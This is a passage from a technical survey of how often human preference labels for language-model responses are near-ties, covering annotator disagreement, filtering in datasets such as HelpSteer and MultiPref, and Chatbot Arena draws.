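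*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses separate votes for this reason. It splits each item's annotators into two groups, calculates the ceiling from one group and scores predictions on the other. Splitting loses a lot of information when each pair has only four votes. A predictor that follows two votes and breaks ties at random is no more accurate than one that follows a single vote, so its accuracy is A, the bottom of the possible range.

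*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers judge each pair of AI-generated graphic designs, shows how easily the two estimates get mixed up. It describes one of its ceilings as the accuracy of a single rater against the majority of the other four, but calculates it as the larger vote count divided by five. That formula includes the rater's own vote and gives 60% on a 3–2 split. If we leave the rater out, each of the three on the winning side faces a 2–2 tie, which counts as half correct, and each of the two on the losing side faces a majority against them, so the accuracy is 30%.

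*TASTE* calculates a second ceiling by assuming perfect predictions on pairs with a 4–1 or 5–0 vote and chance on pairs with a 3–2 vote. But 37.5% of exact ties get a 4–1 or 5–0 vote, and about a quarter of pairs with η = 0.8 get a 3–2 vote, so the vote split is a poor guide to whether an individual pair is a near-tie.

A developer can do better by working with the moments directly, without assuming a shape for the distribution. If the votes in fact come from the beta distribution, and there are plenty of pairs with four votes each, the frequencies of 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2 results narrow the best attainable accuracy to between 77% and 82%. However, α could still be anywhere from zero to infinity.

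More votes help only if the annotators do the same task as the people who label the training data. For an image dataset with about 50 labels per picture, Ushio and colleagues calculate that using vote shares adds a bias of less than 0.3 percentage points. Yet the estimated Bayes error was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing image classifier. They attribute this to the annotators having seen shrunken pictures, which made them less certain than the original labels imply.

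### Substitutes for repeated votes

Developers often have another measure of how close a pair is, such as an annotator's preference strength or a model's predicted probability. To use it in place of η, they have to convert it into a probability. The usual test is calibration, which means that a new annotator should choose the first response in 70% of all pairs with a predicted value of 0.7.

Calibration is not enough to estimate the margin exponent. Ushio and colleagues point out that a measure that assigns 0.5 to every item is perfectly calibrated if both labels are equally common. If there is no uncertainty about any item's label, the true Bayes error is zero, but the estimate from this measure is 50%. A calibrated value is an average of η over all pairs that receive it, which may include both near-ties and clear pairs. If the first response wins 60% of the time among pairs with a particular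 rating, every pair could have η = 0.6, or half could be exact ties and half could have η = 0.7.

The measure only has to order the items correctly by η. Ushio and colleagues prove that one ordinary label per item is enough to estimate the Bayes error if the measure always increases with η. They use isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve that best predicts the labels from the measure. The error of the estimate then falls at least as fast as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of items. If the measure also contains random noise with standard deviation σ, the guarantee worsens by an amount proportional to σ, and it fails if the measure barely changes with η in some range. For near-ties, the critical range is around η = 1/2, where σ has to be small compared with t.

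**Preference strengths.** To calibrate answers such as "slightly better" and "much better", a developer would have to check how often new annotators agree with each. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a similar check on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They set aside one annotator's vote on each pair and kept the pairs where all the others preferred the same response. The held-out annotator agreed 96% of the time when the others' average strength was low, and always when it was in the middle or high range.

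Strength is therefore informative, but Khorasani and colleagues stress that their audit does not show calibration. Requiring the other annotators to be unanimous also removes many of the pairs most likely to be near-ties. Before relying on agreement of exactly 100%, a developer should check whether a dataset's makers had already removed outlying votes.

Reported preference strength can also mislead because it describes one person's view. If annotators split evenly into two firm camps, the pair is an exact tie, but every annotator reports a strong preference. Strength can also mislead if annotators report the reward gap and the noise varies between prompts. A gap of 1 gives η = 0.73 under ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, but only 0.56 if the noise is four times as large.

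An annotator who says they are 90% sure of their own preference has not estimated what share of people would agree. A developer should ask for that share explicitly, and would still need to compare the answers with other people's votes. Annotators also add noise by using percentages differently, since one may say 70% where another would say 90%.

Isotonic regression corrects a consistent distortion in annotators' reported probabilities, but without this correction the estimate of α can be substantially wrong. Suppose annotators exaggerate small differences, reporting 0.60 when η = 0.52 and 0.70 when η = 0.58. If the reported distance from 1/2 grows as the square root of the true distance, as in these examples, a distribution with α = 1 appears to have α = 2.

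Models of comparisons with ties, such as the Rao–Kupper model that Luo and colleagues also cover, add a threshold to Bradley–Terry. An annotator reports a tie if the difference they perceive, including noise, is smaller than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 in units of reward, an annotator reports a tie 24% of the time if the reward gap is 0, 20% if it is 1 and 5% if it is 3. Tie labels are therefore only slightly more common for exact ties than for pairs with a gap of 1, where η = 0.73.

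The share of tie labels also depends on the threshold, which may vary with the instructions and the annotator. To use tie labels as evidence about near-ties, a developer would need to give the same pairs to new annotators who must choose one response.

**Probabilities from a reward model.** *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) plots histograms of the preference probabilities that calibrated reward models assign to pairs they were not calibrated on. Such a histogram depends on both the distribution of η and how well the model distinguishes responses. A calibrated model that cannot distinguish two responses assigns them a probability near 1/2, even if annotators would all agree. An overconfident model pushes probabilities away from 1/2, which hides near-ties.

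The exponent in such a histogram may also come from the network that produced the scores. The argument that gave α = 1 for two responses from the same model also applies to the network's scores, so the histogram can show α = 1 even if the true rewards take only a few distinct values.

With repeated votes, a developer can at least measure how far the model's probabilities are from η. Halpern and colleagues show for groups of reward models that the average squared difference between predictions and vote shares equals the true squared error plus a constant that comes from the small number of votes. The same holds for a single model. The constant is then (1−A)/(2k), or 0.034 for A = 0.73 and k = 4 votes, and the developer can subtract it. If the remaining squared error is 0.01, the model is typically off by 0.1, which is too large an error to identify pairs within 0.05 of 1/2.

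### A study that would bound the share of near-ties

To bound the share of pairs whose preference probability is within t = 0.05 of 1/2, a developer could draw 1,000 training pairs at random, without removing any for low agreement, and collect 100 votes on each. The votes on a pair would come from different, randomly chosen annotators who see the responses in random order and have to pick one. With k votes on a pair whose preference probability is 1/2, the standard error equals t when k = 1/(4t²), which is 100 for t = 0.05.

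The next step is to count the pairs with between 45 and 55 votes for the first response. A pair whose η is within 0.05 of 1/2 falls in this window at least 52% of the time. The share of pairs with η that close to 1/2 is therefore at most the share in the window divided by 0.52, whatever the distribution of η.

| Distribution of η | 2–2 split in 4 votes | 45 to 55 in 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair at 0.839 or 0.161 | 11% | 0 |
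| 46% certain pairs, 54% exact ties | 20% | 39% |
| Beta(0.587, 0.587) | 15% | 7.8% |
| Half at 0.67 or 0.33, half at 0.949 or 0.051 | 15% | 0.4% |

The last two distributions give identical results with four votes but clearly different ones with 100. For the beta distribution, the expected bound is 15%, or about 18% after allowing for sampling error at the 95% level, while the true share is 7%. If none of the 1,000 pairs fell in the window, the bound would be 0.6%.

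The same count gives a lower bound on the share of pairs within a wider distance of 1/2. A pair more than 0.15 from 1/2 lands in the window only about 2% of the time, so if 7.8% of pairs land there, at least 5% of pairs are within 0.15 of 1/2, or at least 4% after allowing for sampling error.

The full set of vote counts can tighten these bounds. A linear program can find the smallest and largest share of near-ties among all distributions of η that fit the counts. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) derives bounds in a similar way for employers who each receive a few fictitious job applications.

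The search has to allow for sampling error in the counts. *Reasonable uncertainty* (Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh, 2025) re-examined an analysis of such job applications in Mexico City. The original estimate was that an employer who calls back one woman and no men is at least 74% likely to be discriminating against men. Allowing for sampling error reduced this lower bound to 2%. For employers who called back four women and no men, the bound fell only from 97% to 88%.

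*Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples* (Basu, Brill and Yekutieli, 2023) gives confidence limits for the share of pairs with η below a chosen value. The limits are valid for any distribution and any number of pairs. If response order is random, the share of near-ties is twice the share of pairs with η below 1/2 + t, minus one. The limits can be wide. In an example with 80 units and 20 trials each, 40% of the probabilities lay below 0.433. The upper confidence limit for that value was 0.47 when calculated from the true probabilities and 0.67 to 0.73 when calculated from the counts, depending on a tuning parameter.

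The study would take 100,000 votes, but the developer could stop early on clear pairs. If at least 18 of the first 20 annotators prefer the same response, the pair is very unlikely to be within 0.05 of 1/2, since a pair that close would produce such agreement at most about 0.1% of the time. For the beta distribution, this rule would end voting early on 43% of pairs and save about 35,000 votes. The number of votes needed rises quickly as t gets smaller. At t = 0.01, the same design would need 2,500 votes per pair, or 2.5 million in total before any early stopping.

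## What do measured distributions of agreement and confidence look like?

Published distributions of human preferences usually show annotators' answers on a rating scale instead of the preference probability η. The wording of the question, the number of annotators and the rules for discarding data all affect these distributions, especially around the middle of the scale, where we would look for near-ties.

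### Forced choices and the filters behind them

HelpSteer2-Preference is a dataset of about 9,000 response pairs that the chipmaker Nvidia collected for training reward models. Three to five annotators judged each pair (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024). They chose among six answers, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), or said that neither response was valid. The scale had no "equal" option because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

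The same annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness. When the two ratings were equal, the annotators still consistently preferred one of the responses in 45.5% of cases. A dataset that derived preferences from the ratings would record all of these pairs as ties.

The instructions also affect η. Annotators were told to prefer the shorter of two responses if they considered them tied in every other respect. If they follow this rule, annotators with no other preference will all choose the same response, which moves η away from 1/2. For the two necklace answers, everyone who was otherwise indifferent would choose the 53-word reply.

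Wang and colleagues average the three most similar answers for each pair and round to the nearest whole number. They drop the pair if these three answers span more than 2 points, which removes 10% of tasks. The distribution of the rounded averages has a single peak at 0, with 22% of the remaining pairs at 0, 33% at ±1 and 45% at ±2 or ±3.

Annotators cannot answer 0, so an average of 0 requires both positive and negative answers. Three answers with mixed signs span more than 2 points, and so fail the filter, unless each is −1 or +1. Every average of 0 is therefore a split between slight preferences. For every other pair that passes the filter, the answers that count all favour the same response.

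Those pairs may still have no clear winner. If half of all annotators would answer −2 and half would answer +2, the pair is an exact tie, but the result depends on how many annotators judge it.

| Annotators | Dropped because the answers span more than 2 points | Kept as a unanimous preference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

With five annotators, at least three must be on the same side, and the procedure keeps those three. If the two groups answer −1 and +1 instead, the percentages are the same, but the pairs in the middle column average 0 and stay in the released data.

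Agreement after filtering is therefore a poor measure of how much people agree. Wang and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. For the raw answers, κ is 0.489. It rises to 0.843 after they select the most similar answers and drop pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they also remove pairs whose average is zero. If every pair divided people evenly into two groups with firm, opposite preferences, and each pair had five annotators, the same procedure would raise κ from 0 to 1.

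The discarded pairs put an upper limit on raw agreement. Those with a wide spread or a zero average make up about 30% of tasks. In all of them, even the three most similar answers include votes for both responses, so three randomly chosen annotators would split on at least about 30% of tasks. All three would then agree on at most about 70% of tasks, and two random annotators would agree on at most about 80%. This limits the best attainable accuracy on unfiltered tasks to about 89%.

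A developer could try to estimate the margin exponent α from these data by treating the average preference as a measure of distance from a tie. An average of 0 covers the range from −0.5 to 0.5, which contains 22% of pairs. The range from −1.5 to 1.5 is three times as wide and contains 55%, or 2.5 times as many, which gives α ≈ 0.84. But Wang and colleagues train their reward models only on the pairs with non-zero averages. For those pairs, the same method gives α = ∞, so the data appear to satisfy the Massart condition only because of the filtering.

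Other datasets apply even stricter rules. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offered annotators an "about the same" option but tested its models only on pairs labeled "much better", because annotators who repeated their judgments three days later were too inconsistent on the "slightly better" pairs.

### One question, two shapes

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about more than 40,000 pairs and combined the answers in almost the same way. The average preferences in the General, STEM (science and mathematics) and Code subsets have two peaks, near −2 and +2. The fourth subset, Multilingual, has one peak near 0, like HelpSteer2-Preference.

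Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the three subsets with two peaks, may have trained them to give stronger judgments than the annotators from Translated, the vendor for the Multilingual subset. Second, the multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations from before April 2023, when chatbots were weaker and people may have asked them easier questions. Different models' responses may differ less on easy questions.

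| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One, at 0 |
| HelpSteer3 General | Scale AI | WildChat | Two, near ±2 |
| HelpSteer3 STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | Two, near ±2 |
| HelpSteer3 Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Two, near ±2 |
| HelpSteer3 Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | One, near 0 |

Neither reason fits all five rows. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, but that dataset has one peak. The Code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but the Code subset has two peaks. Both factors may matter, or Scale AI may have instructed its annotators differently in the second project.

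Averaging and rounding also help produce the two peaks. Suppose annotators who prefer a response are equally likely to call it slightly better, better or much better. Of the 27 possible combinations of three answers, 19 have an average that rounds to 2, while four round to 1 and four to 3. The rounded averages would then peak at ±2 even though the individual answers do not. This cannot explain why the datasets differ, because both use the same averaging.

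Zero averages are also much more common in HelpSteer2-Preference (22%) than in HelpSteer3-Preference (5.6%). These shares follow from the numbers of training pairs that Khorasani and colleagues report before and after removing zeros. A developer who estimated α from the averages would get a value below 1 where the distribution peaks at 0 and above 1 where it dips there, and could mistake a difference between two annotation projects for a difference in how fast reward models can learn.

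### Why held-out annotators almost always agreed

Khorasani and colleagues' check on HelpSteer3 seems to be more direct evidence, because it compares a held-out vote with the other votes on the same pair whenever those are unanimous. The number of votes behind each agreement rate helps explain the results.

| Average strength of the other votes | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
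| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

None of the almost 4,000 held-out votes in the last two rows disagreed. If the votes were independent, this would suggest that η is very close to 0 or 1 for pairs with strong preferences.

But the filters guarantee this result. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps only the three most similar votes for each pair, and these can favour different responses only if all three are slight preferences. A held-out vote can therefore disagree only when the other two votes are both slight, so every disagreement falls in the first row.

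The filters also explain the 96.35%. A pair on which all three annotators agree contributes three held-out votes to the check, all of which count as agreement. A pair with a two-to-one split contributes only the dissenter's vote, because the other two annotators agree only when the dissenter is held out, and that vote always counts as a disagreement. The check covers 2,467 pairs and 7,165 held-out votes. If each pair has three votes, 118 of the pairs must be splits, and 118 disagreements among 3,236 votes give an agreement rate of 96.35%.

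So the check measures how many two-to-one splits survived the filters (about 5% of pairs), not how often a new annotator would agree. Khorasani and colleagues note that agreement with the votes behind a pair's overall label is not an independent check. The held-out votes have a similar problem, because the dataset's makers compared all the votes on a pair when deciding which three to keep.

### Shares of votes

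Vote shares are closer to η than preference strengths are. Halpern and colleagues report the average share of votes that went to the majority response in each of four datasets. Small panels inflate this average, so the last column of the table gives the value we would expect if every pair were an exact tie and every vote a coin flip.

| Dataset | Votes per pair | Source of the votes | Average majority share | Coin flips |
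|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Crowdworkers and experts | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | Annotators' helpfulness ratings | 74% | 69–75% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | People comparing two summaries | 84% | about 64% |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | Reward models | 76% | 62% |

The figure for MultiPref is lower than coin flips would give, which is impossible if four annotators from one population vote independently and must choose between two responses. The most likely cause is tie labels, which MultiPref's five-point scale allows. Halpern and colleagues exclude ties, but they list 0.25 among the possible vote shares. A majority share of 0.25 could occur if one annotator chose a response, the other three called the pair a tie, and the total still counted all four. Another possibility is that crowdworkers and experts systematically preferred different responses.

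*Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that, in the same dataset, the two experts who judged a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. The scale includes ties, so some of these disagreements may be between a tie and a preference rather than between opposite preferences. The labels also favour the second response by 1.78 to 1. Either the better response came second more often or the annotators were biased towards that position, so we cannot assume that the distribution of η is symmetric around 1/2.

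For HelpSteer2, Halpern and colleagues derive votes from the separate helpfulness ratings. The resulting average is within the range expected from coin flips, even though the annotators' raw preferences agree much more than they would by chance. Equal ratings probably explain much of this gap, since they give neither response a vote. PersonalLLM's "annotators" are ten reward models, not humans, so its vote shares show how much those models disagree.

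In the remaining dataset, Reddit TL;DR, people compared two summaries of a forum post. Its average of 84% is well above the value for coin flips, so many of its pairs must have a fairly clear winner. But the average barely narrows down the share of near-ties. If every pair had eight votes, 44% of the pairs could be exact ties and the rest unanimous. Alternatively, every pair could have η of about 0.84 or 0.16, with no near-ties.

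The full distribution of vote shares would rule out only a few of these possibilities. With eight votes per pair, the variance formula in *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives an exact tie's vote share a standard error of 0.18, so a tie often gets the same vote share as a pair with η = 0.65. The pairs may also be unrepresentative, because most comparisons in the original dataset have only one label and Halpern and colleagues keep the small fraction with at least two.

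A dataset with 20 or more votes per pair would be much more informative. Of these four datasets, Reddit TL;DR has the most human votes per pair, and *Whose Gold?* notes that few preference datasets keep each annotator's labels. Collecting 20 or more labels per item is feasible, since Ushio and colleagues estimated the Bayes error using an image dataset with about 50 labels per picture, though its annotators identified what was in a picture rather than comparing two responses.

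Agreement can be much lower than in these datasets. In *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared AI-made reconstructions of scientific figures as editable slides. On the 154 pairs with more than one annotator, independent annotators agreed 59.1% of the time. If they had only two options, the best attainable accuracy would be between 59% and 71%. Yet an automated judge matched 72.4% of the human votes that favoured one of the reconstructions.

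The judge may exceed this limit because the agreement rate comes from 154 pairs, which gives it a margin of error of about 8 points. A true rate of 65% would raise the upper limit to 77%. The rate may also count a tie label as a disagreement with a vote for either side, and about 30% of all annotations expressed no preference. Depending on the explanation, these figures could come from many near-ties or from pairs that all have η around 0.7 or 0.3.

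### Draws in chatbot arenas

Arena sites produce far more votes, but usually only one for each pair of responses, because every visitor writes their own prompt. So the only sign of a near-tie is the visitor's statement that neither response is better. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena, which cover text chatbots (106,000 votes), search assistants (24,000) and models that interpret images (30,000). Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were draws.

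Tang and colleagues argue that draws depend more on the question than on whether the two models are equally good. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. The difference between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were rarer, by 4% to 11%, only among the 10% of votes with the largest differences. Rating systems also predicted later votes a little better when they ignored draws than when they used them to move the two models' ratings closer together.

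This is good evidence that a draw does not show that two models are equally good. It is weaker evidence about whether the two responses are nearly tied. Even if every draw were a near-tie, a moderate difference between models would have little effect. In the earlier example with standard normal rewards, near-ties are only 6% rarer when one model wins 59% of comparisons than when the models are equal, and 22% rarer when it wins 68%. (*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a larger difference, with nearly twice as many tie labels among evenly matched models as for the median pair.)

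We might also expect the link with easy questions if many draws are near-ties. When both chatbots correctly answer a simple factual question, their responses are often almost equally good. Such prompts have a small spread of rewards, which produces many near-ties.

Some draws have a different meaning, however, because Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". These add up to 35.7%, so the draws that Tang and colleagues counted probably include both.

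The distinction matters because one of two bad responses can still be clearly better. The share of "both are bad" votes also depends on how demanding the voters are. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions did not change. Within pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed about the same. The stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner did not change during 2024.

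If a developer counted every draw as a near-tie, near-ties would appear to rise by about 1.6 points a month, even though the other votes show no sign that preferences between the two models were moving closer to an even split. Chen and colleagues find the same increase among voters who returned over time and for easy prompts in English, so they attribute it mainly to rising standards.

The share of ordinary ties also depends on the annotators. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected pairwise judgments of aesthetic quality. Some annotators never reported a tie, while one reported ties in 25.7% of comparisons. Annotators who reported more ties tended to agree less with the group's overall ranking, so a tie label may reflect an annotator's habits or lack of attention as much as the closeness of the pair.

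*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers annotators separate answers for "both good" and "both poor". At least three trained annotators judge each pair of role-played replies, and the dataset keeps only pairs with a majority answer. This removes some of the pairs most likely to be near-ties. If a third of annotators prefer each reply and the remaining third call both good, three annotators will give three different answers 22% of the time. In a separate check on 152 samples, individual annotators matched the experts' label 83.55% of the time. We cannot convert this figure into an agreement rate between two annotators, because the experts' label is a consensus.

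### The shape near η = 1/2

We cannot tell from any of these sources whether the distribution of η at 1/2 has a hole, is flat or has a peak. The table lists the shape each dataset appears to show and the main reason we cannot assume that the distribution of η has the same shape.

| Data | Apparent shape near a tie | Distribution of η near 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, all released pairs | Peak | Cannot tell. The scale measures strength, and the filters keep some exact ties as unanimous preferences |
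| HelpSteer2-Preference, training pairs | Hole | Cannot tell. Removing the zero averages creates the hole |
| HelpSteer3 General, STEM and Code | Dip | Cannot tell. The shape may depend on the annotation project, and averaging favours ±2 |
| HelpSteer3 Multilingual | Peak | Cannot tell. It has a different vendor and older prompts than most of the other subsets |
| Held-out votes in HelpSteer3 | Hole for strong preferences | Cannot tell. The filters guarantee 100% agreement |
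| MultiPref, four votes per pair | Many split votes | Cannot tell. Tie labels probably lower the vote shares |
| Reddit TL;DR, 7.6 votes per pair | Mostly large majorities | Cannot tell. The average allows anything from no near-ties to 44% exact ties |
| Reconstructed figures, 154 pairs | Low agreement | Cannot tell. There are few pairs, and ties may count as disagreement |
| Chatbot Arena, one vote per pair | 18.7% ties, 17.0% "both are bad" | Cannot tell. Draws also depend on the voter's standards and habits |
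| Role-played replies, at least three votes | None published | Cannot tell. The dataset excludes pairs without a majority |

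## Are near-ties individual indecision or disagreement between people?

A preference probability near 1/2 can arise because each annotator wavers between the two responses or because annotators with settled tastes split about evenly. To distinguish these cases, let p be the probability that a particular annotator prefers the first response. The preference probability η is the average of p over all annotators.

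Suppose that, of the two necklace answers, half of the annotators choose the short one 95% of the time and the other half choose the long one 95% of the time. Then η is 1/2, and a model without information about the annotator gets 50% of labels right whatever it predicts, but it can get 95% right if its input includes which half the annotator belongs to. If every annotator had p = 1/2 instead, η would be the same, but information about the annotator would not improve accuracy.

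One label per annotator cannot distinguish individual indecision from disagreement between people, however many annotators there are. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* and add a third case, in which people have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. The Bradley–Terry model does not identify the cause of a near-tie either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes an interpretation of the model in which each annotator always gives the same answer to a given comparison, and all the randomness comes from which annotator the developer draws.

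A second label from the same annotator does help. Two different annotators disagree with probability 2η(1−η). One annotator gives two different answers with probability 2p(1−p), which we average over annotators. Subtracting gives

(disagreement between two annotators) − (disagreement of one annotator with themselves) = 2 × (variance of p)

In the necklace example, two annotators disagree 50% of the time, but the same annotator gives different answers only 9.5% of the time. If everyone wavered, both figures would be 50%. Saravanan and colleagues derive the identity behind these figures and check their theory on simulated data. The identity assumes that an annotator's repeated answer is independent of the first, so annotators who remember their answers will look more decided than they are. Repeating questions also cannot distinguish wavering from having no preference at all. To distinguish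 them, annotators must be given a way to decline.

### The margin depends on whose preference the model predicts

Whether a low-noise condition holds depends on the target. In the next table, the same two groups judge the necklace pair.

| Target | Chance of preferring the long answer | Accuracy lost by predicting the wrong winner |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, groups equal in size | 0.50 | 0 points |
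| Everyone, 51% in the group that likes long answers | 0.509 | 1.8 points |
| One member of that group | 0.95 | 90 points |

If the groups' sizes vary continuously from pair to pair, some pairs will be arbitrarily close to an even split. The margin exponent α for the majority's preference is then typically 1, even though every individual satisfies the Massart condition with h = 0.45.

Real individuals probably have near-ties of their own. Suppose a person's reward gap is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, both normal with a standard deviation of 2. For one person, 5.7% of pairs have p within 0.05 of 1/2. For the whole population, about 13% of pairs have η that close to 1/2, because opposite personal tastes partly cancel. In both cases α = 1, but the constant C in the Tsybakov condition is 1.1 for the individual and 2.6 for the majority.

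Personalising can also create ties on a particular pair. If 60% of people prefer the first response 95% of the time and the other 40% are indifferent, η is 0.77 for the whole population but exactly 0.5 for each indifferent person.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, show that knowing the user never lowers the best attainable accuracy, since the average of max(p, 1−p) is at least max(η, 1−η). But using that information means choosing from a larger set of models, and their bound on the error grows with the size of that set. When everyone agrees, the extra models bring no benefit and generally loosen the bound.

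To reduce the number of comparisons needed from each person, Barreto and colleagues train features that all users share, so a new user needs only one weight per feature. With ten weights, the earlier formula for normal rewards gives an excess error of about 3.5 points after 100 comparisons from that person, and 0.35 points after 1,000. Few people provide that many. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite a Chatbot Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. *PEBS* (2026) proposes a compromise that pulls each annotator's estimate towards the pool's average.

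A developer might also want the response with the higher average reward, which is not always the one that most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people have a reward gap of 2 in favour of the short answer and 40% have a gap of 4 in favour of the long one. The short answer wins 54% of comparisons, but the long one's average reward is higher by 0.4. An η near 1/2 does not mean that the two average rewards are close, and a developer cannot tell which is higher from one comparison per person. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per person and task to rank by average reward grows with the logarithm of one over the smallest difference in average reward.

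### What annotators disagree about

The best-known evidence for settled differences between people comes from Zhang and colleagues. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of the preferences was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

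Diverging pairs were then sampled, read and assigned causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
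| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports only the weaker claim that the responses usually differ in ways people could reasonably disagree about. Nobody asked the same annotators to judge the pairs again, so we don't know whether their choices were stable. Someone with no firm view on length, for example, may choose the long answer one time and the short one the next. Disagreement alone doesn't show that annotators have settled tastes, because four annotators who each flipped a coin would disagree on 87.5% of pairs.

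Reward models often score one response well above the other even when annotators split. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 when some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Using a small score gap to identify these split pairs worked slightly worse than chance with ordinary Bradley–Terry models.

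Some of this decisiveness is justified, because a three-to-one vote counts as diverging and may come from a pair with η = 0.75. The averages also measure the gap between the higher-scored response and the other one, so they would be positive even if the scores were pure noise. Still, a developer could not use small score gaps in these models to count near-ties.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. These models were better at finding the divisive pairs, but their accuracy on MultiPref was almost the same as that of the best Bradley–Terry model (66.4% compared with 66.3%). This is expected because accuracy depends only on predicting which response is more likely to be preferred.

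### When the same person judges again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response 68.0% of the time.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–77% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 61–87% |
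| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–79% |

The ranges were calculated as if the 75 judgments were independent, but they should be wider because only ten people made those judgments. The difference between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance.

If the 68% figure is right, individuals waver substantially. The formula that links agreement between annotators to the best attainable accuracy also applies to one person's repeated answers. It implies that even a model given every individual's p could predict only between 68% and 80% of these people's labels, compared with 95% in the two-group example. The true limits may be somewhat higher, because the scale had an "about the same" option and a switch to it counted as a failure to repeat.

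The study cannot show how much of the disagreement between people comes from individual indecision. Participants judged answers to their own questions, written with or without their personal details, so no second person judged the same pairs. The researchers also selected pairs whose responses differed substantially.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* measures both individual consistency and agreement between experts, though for Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts each saw 30 pairs twice and each repeated between 78.3% and 93.3% of their answers. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of judgments, and at least four agreed on 65.6%. These figures imply that two different experts agree 63% to 70% of the time. If the typical expert repeats about 86% of answers, individual indecision explains somewhat less than half of the disagreement, and stable differences between experts explain the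 rest. The split may differ for chatbot answers, where *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators were often inconsistent when the responses were complex and high-quality.

Ratings can shift even more than choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 20% of the 683 cases where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". Such shifts don't necessarily change which response a person would choose, because someone who scores more generously one day may raise both scores and leave their order unchanged.

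### Experts and crowdworkers

If people have stable differences in preference, the choice of annotators affects η. *Whose Gold?* compares the judgments of the two crowdworkers and two experts who rated each MultiPref pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The groups differed on 23.6% of these pairs when cases where one group chose a winner and the other called a tie are included.

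Chance could produce such reversals even if the pools didn't differ. If both pools had the same η on each pair, either 0.82 or 0.18, and nobody reported ties, the pools would still pick opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each was unanimous. A better test is whether an expert and a crowdworker disagree more often than two experts or two crowdworkers do.

In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of only about 1 point if the models appeared equally often. The two groups therefore seem to have somewhat different tastes, though not different enough to change the models' ranking.

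### When the noise varies by prompt

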